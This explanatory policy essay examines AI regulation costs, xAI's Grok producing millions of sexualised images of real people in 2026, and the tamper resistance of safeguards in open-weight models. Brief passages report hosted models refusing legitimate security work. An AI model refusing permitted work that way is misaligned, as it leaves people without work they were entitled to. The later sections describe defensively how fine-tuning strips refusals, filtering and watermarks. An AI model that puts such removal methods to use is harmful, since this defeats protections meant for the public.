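NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025) summarises work by Jia, Jin, Leccese and Wagman, who examined 97,717 investments in American and EU ventures from 2014 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, the monthly number of EU deals led by American investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the United States, and the amount invested fell by 13%. The researchers estimated the loss at about $1.6 billion a year.

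Four researchers found no statistically significant fall in investment by EU investors in EU ventures. American investors partly returned, often by joining a European investor who knew the rules instead of leading the deal. New ventures that had never raised money suffered most, along with those whose business depended on data. Two of the researchers acknowledge support from the Data Catalyst Institute.

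This pattern fits the idea that a law deters investment most while it is new. Investors who don't understand a rule avoid the companies it covers until they learn the rule or find partners who understand it. Frequent changes can therefore deter investment even when each one improves the rule, since investors have to learn it again. This is a drawback of the regular updates that supporters of binding AI rules recommend.

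### How far this applies to AI

The GDPR applies to nearly anyone who handles personal data about people in the EU, including a student with a small free app, while the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to a handful of very large companies. A developer that earns over $500 million a year won't abandon a model because it has to publish a safety framework, so these laws are unlikely to reduce the number of new products the way a broad privacy law might.

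Like the GDPR, the high-risk rules in the EU's AI Act will apply to many small companies, such as one that sells software for sorting job applications. Successful AI products are probably as hard to predict as successful phone apps, so compliance costs that discourage companies from entering the market could keep out some very good products. The AI rules may reduce revenue less than the GDPR did, since they don't take away a source of income as it did by restricting advertising based on personal data.

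Technical safeguards can affect small companies in the same way. A start-up that builds a tool for hospital security teams on a hosted model earns less if the model refuses part of the work. This loss counts as an increase in Δ in the model of the developer's decision, even though no law requires the refusals. Trusted access could reduce the loss if start-ups can qualify for it.

### What the AI Act costs

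Official estimates put the cost of the AI Act's high-risk rules well below what many critics expect. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimated that complying would cost companies and public bodies a total of €100 million to €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI. Verifying that a system complies could cost another 2–5%.

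For a single application, the European Commission's *Impact assessment / Proposal for a Regulation laying down requirements for Artificial Intelligence* gives one-off costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for meeting the requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or €9,000 to €14,500 in total. The board that reviews the Commission's impact assessments gave this one a negative opinion.

Other estimates are much higher. One critic said a small business could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk product if it also had to set up a quality management system. CEPS (2021), a Brussels think tank, replied that this figure was too high and that the critic had counted whole sectors of the economy as high-risk, when the act covers only particular uses within them. In education, for instance, the act covers AI that assesses students or decides who gets a place, but not every program a school might use.

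The official figures date from 2021, before the act had a chapter on general-purpose models, so they leave out the duties that matter most for generative AI. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), written to support the amendment of the act, also repeats the range of €100 million to €500 million as a cost "per year", although the 2021 summary gave it as a total by 2025. If the earlier wording was right, the later document overstates the annual cost.

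The 2025 document then estimates what the missing technical standards would have cost. From a survey of companies, the Commission's staff worked out that compliance without standards would be about 34% more expensive. They applied this to the old range and added €100 million for verification:

0.34 × (€100 million + €100 million) = €68 million a year

0.34 × (€500 million + €100 million) = €204 million a year

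Postponing the rules until the standards exist would avoid this. The estimate is rough because many of the companies surveyed couldn't give a figure. But it suggests that part of the burden comes from not knowing what a rule requires, and officials can reduce that part without weakening the rule.

The Commission expected the whole amendment to save €297 million to €433 million a year. More than half of that would come from dropping the duty to ensure that staff understand AI. The Commission assumed that 222,750 companies with at least ten employees use AI and that each would save €1,000 a year. The €1,000 figure is little more than a guess. The final law also kept a softer version of the duty, so the real saving is probably smaller.

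These figures exclude products that companies never launch. In an October 2025 survey reported in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, one-third of European developers at small tech companies had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, while 60% had not. The AI Act's high-risk rules didn't apply yet, and the developers mostly blamed data handling and safety checks. A removed feature may have mishandled people's data, so its removal isn't necessarily a loss to the public.

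### Whether rules can help companies

Share prices give some idea of what investors expect from AI rules. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), published by the International Monetary Fund, examines stock returns around the European Commission's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021. Returns were higher for companies that both did more business in the EU and were hiring AI staff faster. The effect was stronger for companies working on high-risk AI and for those with earlier compliance experience, and neither size nor lobbying explained it.

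The paper's explanation for the higher returns of experienced companies is that knowing how to deal with EU regulation became more valuable. This contradicts the idea that investors saw the act only as a burden. But a company can gain from a rule that keeps its rivals out, which is good for its shareholders and bad for innovation. The higher returns are as consistent with that explanation as with one in which rules make customers more willing to buy.

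Italian companies more exposed to generative AI underperformed by about 8.7% while a sudden ban made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy in 2023, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, the investment firm Mirova's summary of research by Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and Ni. Investors evidently thought that losing the tool was costly. That is a good reason to avoid abrupt bans, but it tells us little about the cost of a filter or a reporting duty that leaves the tool in use.

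The Commission argued in 2021 that the act would help small firms in particular. It reasoned that customers who trust AI in general will buy from a company they don't know, whereas a large company can rely on its brand. The argument is plausible, especially for buyers such as a hospital that can't check a supplier's claims. But it was a prediction, and the share price study doesn't test it.

There is better evidence that guardrails can change what developers work on. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after the GDPR, though this partly continued an earlier trend. No law required Anthropic's classifiers, but the company wanted a safeguard it could afford to run on every request, and its researchers cut the cost of their exchange classifier about 40-fold. Companies have little reason to look for such savings unless the law or their own policies require safeguards.

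### Relief for small firms

Legislators often try to protect innovation by exempting small companies or asking less of them. California simply exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The EU kept small companies under its high-risk rules because their software can affect millions of people, but offered them lighter paperwork and help with compliance.

The "small mid-caps" that the 2026 amendment added are slightly larger companies, with fewer than 750 employees and no more than €150 million in turnover, according to ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026). ACT, a trade association, had complained that the high-risk duties were out of proportion for small companies, and it welcomes the amendment as a partial answer. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), small mid-caps get simpler documentation, more proportionate quality management,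 tailored caps on penalties and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under a regulator's supervision.

The documentation relief is worth very little. The Commission's staff estimate that it saves a small mid-cap €2,000 per high-risk system, a quarter of the €8,000 they expect the paperwork to cost. They put the total at €2.5 million a year for 1,250 companies. Their own assumptions give a smaller number. Of 38,000 small mid-caps, they assume that 41% use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that the rules affect a tenth of the developers:

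38,000 × 0.41 × ⅓ × 0.1 ≈ 520 companies

At €2,000 each, that is about €1 million a year across the whole EU. Access to a sandbox may help a young company more than the simpler forms do, because the company can find out from the regulator whether its product complies before spending money on a launch.

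## Grok's image editing: safeguards and laws added after the harm

Because safeguards cost money and turn some users away, a company may be tempted to release a feature first and restrict it only after people complain. In January 2026, Elon Musk's xAI restricted its chatbot Grok after users of X, his social network, had used it to undress people in photographs. This should be a fairly easy case for late fixes, because xAI hosts Grok and could change it for everyone at once, and because nearly everybody condemns the harm.

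Safeguards and laws added after harmful images appear can stop a service from making more of them, remove those that have already spread, or prevent people from making them with other tools. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

### How many images Grok made

X users could tag Grok's account under someone else's photo and ask for an altered version, which Grok posted as a public reply. Abusers therefore needed neither editing skills nor an audience of their own. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that users made large numbers of requests to undress women and children in real photos from late December 2025. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that the victims included Sweden's deputy prime minister and a child whose before-school selfie a user had altered.

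Conger and her colleagues at *The New York Times* found that Grok posted 4.4 million images in nine days. At least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, made a separate estimate from a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in 11 days. According to The Independent, it used AI to help sort them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 images in the sample, or 65%, were sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million.

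The two estimates are closer than they look, since the CCDH also counted men and children and covered two more days. With a sample of 20,000, sampling error could shift the 65% figure by less than a percentage point, so any serious error would come from how the images were sorted. The CCDH didn't examine the original photos or the requests, or establish whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. So some of the images may show adults who had asked Grok to edit photos of themselves.

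The CCDH's estimate for children, 23,338 images, is less certain because it rests on few examples:

23,338 ÷ 4,620,000 × 20,000 ≈ 101 images in the sample

With so few, chance alone could put the true number between about 19,000 and 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is too definite. The CCDH counted sexualised images of people who were probably children, and not all of these would necessarily meet a legal definition of abuse material. But even 19,000 would mean more than 1,700 of these sexualised images a day.

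| Date | xAI and X | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | Misuse of Grok becomes widespread | |
| 4–5 January 2026 | X warns users against illegal requests | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X |
| 9–12 January | X limits Grok's image tools to paying subscribers | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens an investigation |
| 14–15 January | X blocks edits that put real people in revealing clothing | California is investigating |
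| 26 January | | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 3–6 February | | The UK's privacy regulator opens an investigation; creating intimate images without consent becomes a crime in the UK |
| 19 May | | A 48-hour removal deadline takes effect in the US |
| 14 October | X has tightened its age checks on pornography | Ofcom narrows its investigation |
| 2 December | | The EU's ban on nudification tools applies |

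### What xAI restricted and what still worked

X first responded on 4 January, when its safety team said that it removed illegal content and suspended accounts, and threatened consequences for anyone who used Grok to make such content. xAI acknowledged "lapses in safeguards" and said it was working on them, but according to Zeale, it had not announced even a partial suspension of the feature by 7 January.

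Punishing people who make these images is reasonable, but X could do so only after Grok had published them. The CCDH estimated that Grok was making about 190 sexualised images a minute, far more than investigators could follow up. xAI could have made Grok refuse the requests.

Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues that xAI removed the safeguards or never built them, for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She too rejects the idea that they lapsed. She cites internal documents, reported by *The Washington Post*, that suggest Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. That is very few for a service with tens of millions of users, which supports her view that xAI neglected safety but doesn't establish why.

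On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation and editing to paying subscribers (Nolan, 2026). This may have deterred some people, since a payment makes a user easier to identify, but it left subscribers free to continue. Kotaku also pointed out that, contrary to X's claim, people could still use the image tools without a subscription.

The second restriction, announced on 14 January, went much further. The company said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop Grok's account from editing photos of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). This applied to every user, including subscribers. X also said Grok would no longer generate images of real people in a state of undress "where it is illegal", as SiliconANGLE's *After backlash, X restricts Grok from generating sexualized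 images of real people* (2026) reports. That promise made the safeguard depend on local law, so a country could change what Grok did there by changing its law.

Musk publicly invited people to try to break Grok's image moderation, and journalists soon found gaps in it. The Verge reported, according to TechSpot, that people in the UK could still use free accounts to undress real women in photos, although X had announced a block that included the UK. Futurism reported that the separate Grok app and website were also still producing realistic nude images of real people on 15 January. xAI had evidently concentrated on Grok's account on X, where the results were public.

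Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images when users said outright that the subject hadn't consented. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated the finding in October without dating the tests, so it is weak evidence of how Grok behaved by then.

The January block probably stopped much of the abuse, because it closed the easiest route, in which a single request both made an image and published it under the victim's own post. But determined users could still make images in the app and then post them. Nobody can calculate the reduction from the two estimates, since both cover the days before the block.

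Musk complained that Grok's critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*. This is a poor objection to the restriction on Grok, because people can still criticise a politician, or mock her with an edited picture, without digitally undressing her. Even Narayanan and Kapoor accept refusals of this kind. Censorship is a fair worry when it comes to blocking a whole social network, and Ofcom says it would rarely seek such an order because of the effect on free expression.

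A company can also quietly withdraw a safeguard that it added voluntarily. Jess Asato, a British MP, therefore asked the High Court in July to order xAI to build permanent safeguards into Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). In the United States, Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over deepfakes of her. xAI sued her in return, alleging that she had violated its terms of service. Liability is more promising against xAI than against an anonymous hacker, because the victims at least know which company runs Grok.

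### The laws that already applied

Legislators had foreseen this harm. When the scandal began, some relevant laws were in force, and others had passed but hadn't yet taken effect.

| Law | Position on 1 January 2026 | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | In force | Platforms must assess the risk of illegal content, try to prevent it and remove it quickly |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force | The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their services create |
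| US Take It Down Act, criminal offence | In force | Punishes people who publish intimate images without consent |
| US Take It Down Act, removal duty | Passed, in force from May 2026 | Gives platforms 48 hours to remove a reported image |
| UK offence of creating intimate images | Passed, in force from February 2026 | Punishes people who make such an image or ask for one |
| EU ban on nudification tools | Not yet law | Keeps the tools off the EU market |

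Ofcom acted quickly at first, contacting X on 5 January and opening a formal investigation a week later. When X announced its second restriction, Ofcom (2026) called it "a welcome development" but continued investigating. In February it announced an audit in which its own researchers would use test accounts on X and Grok, according to Digital Policy Alert.

In December 2026 the investigation was still open. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator decided in October to focus on X's duties on illegal content. If Ofcom finds a breach, it must first publish a provisional decision and let X respond. It could then fine X up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. X tightened its age checks after Ofcom raised concerns, but Ofcom says those concerns were not directly related to the reports about Grok that led to the investigation.

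The British law also has a gap. It covers services where users share content with one another, search services and services that publish pornography. Ofcom (2026) concluded in February that it therefore couldn't investigate the separate Grok app for creating illegal images, which journalists had found it was still doing. It could investigate X for spreading them. Like the EU's first draft of the AI Act, the law relied on categories of service that didn't fit a general-purpose chatbot.

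The European Commission's investigation was also undecided at the start of December. X had already published three annual reports on its service's risks under the Digital Services Act, and Vergnolle found that none of them mentioned Grok as a risk. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that X should have assessed Grok because it is either part of X or closely related to it. Coglianese and Crum's proposal to have companies manage their own risks depends on reports like these, and X appears to have left out the most important risk.

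Countries that blocked Grok got faster results. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked it within days of the first restriction, and the Philippines followed. All three restored access by early February after receiving promises of better safeguards. A block gives a company a strong reason to negotiate, but it also takes the chatbot away from everyone using it harmlessly.

American authorities did less at first. Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on 19 January that Grok was still operating in the US with limited government intervention. California was the main exception. Its attorney general investigated xAI and sent a letter demanding that it stop producing such images, according to *X's Appalling Deepfake Problem* (2026). The US Senate also passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue, but the bill still needed the House's approval.

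The investigations may have influenced xAI long before they led to a decision. X announced its strongest restriction nine days after Ofcom first contacted it, when Ofcom was already investigating and two countries had blocked Grok. Public anger may have mattered just as much, so it is impossible to say how much of the change was due to regulators.

### Removing images that had already spread

Changing the model does not remove images that are already online. On 15 January, a day after the second restriction, 29% of the 101 sexualised images of children in the CCDH's sample were still available on X, according to Engadget. Even after X had removed a post, anyone with the direct URL could still open the image. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on Grok's own platform.

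The main American law on removal is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. Its criminal offence, which applied immediately, covers real intimate images and realistic fakes of identifiable people. The penalty is up to two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a way for victims to request removal. They have 48 hours after receiving a valid request to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these platform requirements.

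The deadline came into effect four months too late for the worst of the Grok episode, and it would have been of limited help in January anyway. At Grok's average rate, the number of new sexualised images in 48 hours was:

190 × 60 × 48 ≈ 547,000

The act also covers only nudity and sexual acts, so many of the bikini pictures probably fall outside it. xAI's January restriction is broader in this respect. A victim also has to find an image before she can report it, which is hard if someone has copied it to a site she has never heard of.

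The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected to the removal duty while Congress was considering it. Forty-eight hours may not be enough to establish whether an image is intimate or whether the person consented, so a cautious platform will remove whatever people report. The act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, but doesn't give the person who posted it a right to contest the removal. The exception for matters of public concern applies only to the criminal offence, so a politician could try to use the removal duty against satire or journalism. Trump told Congress in March 2025 that he would use the law himself, saying that nobody was treated worse online than he was.

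Supporters reply that delay does much more harm than a mistaken removal, because a platform can restore a lawful picture a week later but can't make people forget an intimate one. The act also requires each request to include a signature and a good-faith statement that the person did not consent. The harm from delay is a good argument for a short deadline, but it doesn't explain why the act has no appeal process. Congress could add one, along with a penalty for knowingly false requests, without making honest victims wait longer.

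Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeted and Ignored* that the UK now also requires removal within 48 hours, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of whom were women, to sexual deepfakes. Only eight had manipulated images live on the sites. Many of the others appeared on pages that advertised nudification tools beside their names, or in search results that remained after a site had gone offline. The study, which isn't specific to Grok, illustrates how traces of an image can remain after it is removed.

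### Preventing the same use with other tools

Grok made this abuse unusually public, but many websites exist mainly to undress people in photos, and xAI's restrictions had no effect on them. Legislators therefore targeted the tools themselves. In January, the British government confirmed plans to ban such tools. Burton, in *UK steps up action on AI deepfakes as Ofcom probes X*, noted doubts about whether the ban would cover a system like Grok that has many other uses.

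The EU's ban, which took effect on 2 December, avoids that problem by covering general-purpose tools that lack adequate safeguards as well as apps built for nudification (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

On the morning the EU's ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) describes how he and Benjamin Shultz tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman. No site rejected the picture for its content. Eight began undressing the woman without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and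 more than 38 million worldwide.

The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, since the woman didn't exist and the ban protects identifiable people. But the main protection the researchers found was a request to confirm that the person in the picture had consented, usually by ticking a box, which an abuser can also do. Shultz said the ban was "still functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition" (Bot Mutiny, *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect*, 2026).

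NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that only one of the sites, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. One day is too short to judge enforcement, though the sites had known about the ban for months. Ireland will be important in enforcing the ban because Google and Meta have their European headquarters there, but its AI Office was only five months old.

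Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed a new ban or only had to enforce its existing rules. Enforcement might have been enough for X, which already had a duty to assess and reduce its risks. It would have done less about the nudification sites, because the Digital Services Act's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms. Shultz and colleagues note that most of this harm occurs on small sites, often based outside the EU. A ban gives authorities a clear reason to act against those sites, but they still have to reach the operators.

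Regulators may find it easier to reach the companies that nudification sites depend on than the sites' operators. On the day the ban took effect, the European Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps off their services. Mantzarlis and Shultz found that the sites still relied on mainstream companies such as Google and Cloudflare, which helps websites stay online. If these companies refused to serve the sites, they would be harder to find and run, even if their owners never appeared in a European court.

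Regulators also need a way to check whether a site's safeguards work. Testing them on a stranger's photo would be unfair to the stranger, and a picture of an invented person can't show whether the site would protect a real one. Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos, or permission to test the sites with pictures that real people have donated. Closing a site would still leave its model available. At least two of the ten sites sent photos to what they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

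## Whether safeguards survive in models anyone can download

xAI could restrict Grok for everyone at once because Grok ran on xAI's own servers. The developer of an open-weight model has no control over the copies people have downloaded, so any safeguard it relies on has to be in the weights already and has to be hard to remove. No developer has yet found one that would stop a determined attacker. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data comes closest, but it seems to work much better for biology than for hacking.

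### Why most safeguards come off

Refusal training is built into a downloaded model, unlike classifiers and account monitoring, but it leaves the model's dangerous knowledge in place. Researchers quoted by EleutherAI compare fine-tuning to a thin "wrapper" around the model's existing abilities. A fairly small amount of further training can undo refusal training, since the new training only has to change how the model responds and doesn't have to add knowledge.

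"Unlearning" methods try to remove knowledge from a model after training. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in an update to the *International AI Safety Report* that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the effects of these methods.

People can also remove a safeguard by accident. EleutherAI tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal signals when the model deals with a harmful subject. The protection quickly stopped working after the researchers trained the protected models on ordinary encyclopedia text. A hospital that fine-tuned such a model on its own letters might therefore lose the safeguard without noticing.

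A developer that discovers a weakness can publish a safer version, but the old copies remain. Getting people to update is harder than with ordinary software, because a security patch protects the person who installs it, while a criminal has no reason to install an update that makes his model less useful. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the growing cyber abilities of open models "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder.

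Researchers therefore judge a safeguard for open models by its tamper resistance, meaning how much it costs to remove.

### The Deep Ignorance experiments

A model can't be talked into revealing something it never learned. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by EleutherAI with AISI and the University of Oxford, tested whether such ignorance lasts. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on all the text, and removed material related to biological weapons before training the others.

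To find this material, the researchers used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on risky biology. Software then searched the training data for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and were kept. For most of the training, the researchers removed the rest, about 8% of the total. In the last phase, they also tried a milder filter, in which a small classifier checked the documents with two or more terms and kept those it classified as harmless. The classifier used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

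The researchers measured the effect of filtering with multiple-choice questions on subjects related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in themselves. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder test in which a model couldn't compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model in unrelated subjects.

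The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on the risky documents. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, over ten times as much as safeguards added after training had withstood. But it was still very little compared with the original training:

305 million tokens ÷ 550 billion tokens ≈ 0.06%

EleutherAI acknowledges that anyone able to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands more, but its researchers think an attacker would have more trouble finding good material to train on. The project that produced their documents and questions spent over $200,000 on datasets and tests, though it also covered other subjects. Truly dangerous material would require rarer expertise.

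The protection failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions and paired each with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. An agent with a search tool could find such papers itself. EleutherAI replies that a person could use the same search tool without the model, so the model may add little. That is true for an expert, but a novice might gain a lot from a model that explains a paper they can't follow.

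Circuit breaking compensated for a weakness of filtering by making the models worse at using supplied information. However, no combination of defences withstood further training and supplied information together. Teaching the models falsehoods about the dangerous subjects barely helped, and often raised the filtered models' scores.

Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping facts out of a model than for changing how it behaves. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick. EleutherAI's explanation is that a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive, while precise scientific facts come from a small share of its training documents.

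### Cheap to undo in protein models

Scientists usually publish the weights of specialised biology models, which are also small and easy to modify. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) reports how well filtering pretraining data works for these models. Several of the researchers work at AISI.

A protein language model learns from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as a chatbot's model learns from sequences of words. Biologists use it to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without virus proteins in the training data.

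The filtering mainly affected predictions about viral proteins, and it had more effect on larger models. Each model's score measured how well its predictions about mutations agreed with laboratory results, with 1 as perfect agreement. From the smallest model to the largest, the score for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

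But the effect didn't last. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model this took at most 2.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> calculations. Using the rule of six calculations per weight and token, its original training took about:

6 × (3 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (3.15 × 10<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 5.7 × 10<sup>21</sup>

The repair therefore took about 0.4% as much computing as the training, and Maiwald and colleagues put its cost at $47 to $79. At the same prices, it would cost about $15 for a model of 650 million weights. The researchers suggest that the cost could become an obstacle for much larger models, but even a hundredfold increase from $79 would bring it to only about $8,000.

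They also estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. EleutherAI says its models resisted 10,000 steps of training, which Maiwald and colleagues treat as roughly the amount needed to undo the filtering. Either way, an attacker could afford the computing. He would also need suitable data and some skill, though most of the relevant protein data is already public.

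The study covers one family of models and measures predictions about viral proteins, which is far from measuring the ability to cause an outbreak. Most encouragingly, the models learned about a group of viruses mainly from data on that group and generalised little from other viruses. Restricting new data on the most dangerous viruses could therefore help, though data that is already public is as hard to recall as a published model. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends securing datasets on the most dangerous viruses and requiring the screening of DNA orders. It suggests that, as coding agents improve, both measures may hold up better than filtered training data or refusals.

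### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the overlap with programming

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. The model has roughly 3 trillion weights and is one of the best open-weight models for programming.

*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot noticed the model getting better at attacking software as its later training expanded. The company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then measured how often the model could write a working attack on recently disclosed flaws in software such as Linux, given the source code, a short hint and three attempts.

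Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3:

(90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

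The timing of the cuts may partly explain this. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with further training, so the cuts couldn't remove what K3 had learned about security during its original pre-training. EleutherAI, by contrast, filtered its data from the beginning.

The overlap between hacking and programming is probably more important. To find a flaw in the hospital's scheduling program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how the code handles unexpected input and check whether its guess was right. The program's maintainer needs a model with the same skills to fix ordinary bugs. A developer that removed everything useful for hacking would therefore no longer have a good programming model, whereas facts about dangerous pathogens come from a small set of documents that can be left out without harming the rest of the model. Filtering can still remove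 specialised knowledge, such as standard ways of turning a known flaw into an attack, though a strong programming model may work much of that out for itself.

All the scores come from Moonshot's own test. The comparison is still useful because developers rarely publish a model's results both with and without a safeguard. It doesn't include an attempt to restore the missing 9.5 percentage points by fine-tuning, but an attacker whose model already solves 81% of the tasks has little reason to try.

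Moonshot argues that the release is acceptable because K3.1 Pro trails closed models that have been public for at least three months. It doesn't want open weights to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks, and it wants abilities to spread gradually. It adds that open models help defenders, including teams that check old code for flaws. The principle of staying behind closed models is sensible, but it overlooks that people who can use a hosted model can't necessarily misuse it. If the closed models block requests to write attacks, an equally capable open model can give criminals something new even if it arrives months later.

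In December, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Claude Mythos 5, a model released in June that Anthropic restricts access to. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes tests on three simulated computer networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi completed the whole attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. With so few attempts, the difference means little. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network, and none of the networks had people defending them, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-defended company.

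Kimi didn't refuse any of AISI's tasks, and the testers didn't need to jailbreak or modify it. Refusal training wouldn't have stopped a skilled attacker, but it might have stopped some people who don't know how to remove it.

### Image models and watermarks

Misuse of open image models is already common. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual images of children. They add that people have fine-tuned many open models for harmful tasks or to disable their safeguards. Removing abusive images from the training data is necessary but not sufficient, because a model can still produce such images by combining what it learned from separate, lawful pictures.

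Developers and legislators hope to trace some of this output with watermarks. A watermark is a signal, often imperceptible to people, that software can detect in a generated image, video or text. It can help platforms label synthetic pictures or researchers study how they spread. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that machines can detect.

Bengio and colleagues caution that fairly simple processing can remove, forge or degrade watermarks. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove a picture is real. Someone could also add a forged watermark to a real photograph, which would let a politician dismiss genuine evidence against him as AI-generated.

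Open weights make the problems with watermarks worse. If a separate program adds the watermark after the model makes an image, someone running the model at home can skip that program. A developer can instead train the model to watermark its own images, but further training may weaken the watermark. Even an intact watermark may identify only the model. A hosted service could check its records to find the account that made an image, but nobody keeps such records for a downloaded copy.

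Watermarks are most useful against careless people and for labelling the output of companies that follow the rules. They do little for the victim of a fake intimate image, who is humiliated even if everyone knows a machine made it.

### What people gain from open weights

One reason to publish open weights, even though they make misuse so hard to control, is that they lower costs. A company can adapt a model that someone else paid to train and choose the cheapest way to run it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the programming start-up Cursor had used Kimi to help build its own coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash used it for "lower-level work". Open models let small firms compete with much larger ones and make it harder for the developers of closed models to raise their prices.

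Another reason is privacy, since a hospital can run an open model on its own computers and never send patients' records to an AI company. It can also keep using a version that works well, whereas the developer of a hosted model might withdraw it, raise the price or change it so that it refuses requests the hospital depends on. Hugging Face needed this independence when its usual model refused to help investigate an attack.

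Researchers benefit too, because they can examine and alter the model itself. EleutherAI published its filtered and unfiltered models so that others could study the effects of the filtering, which they couldn't do through a chat window. Bengio and colleagues note that developers of closed models often adopt safety techniques that began in open ones.

Users of open-weight models aren't always fully independent of the developer. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3's licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model, but some businesses that sell access to it need a separate agreement with its developer, Moonshot.

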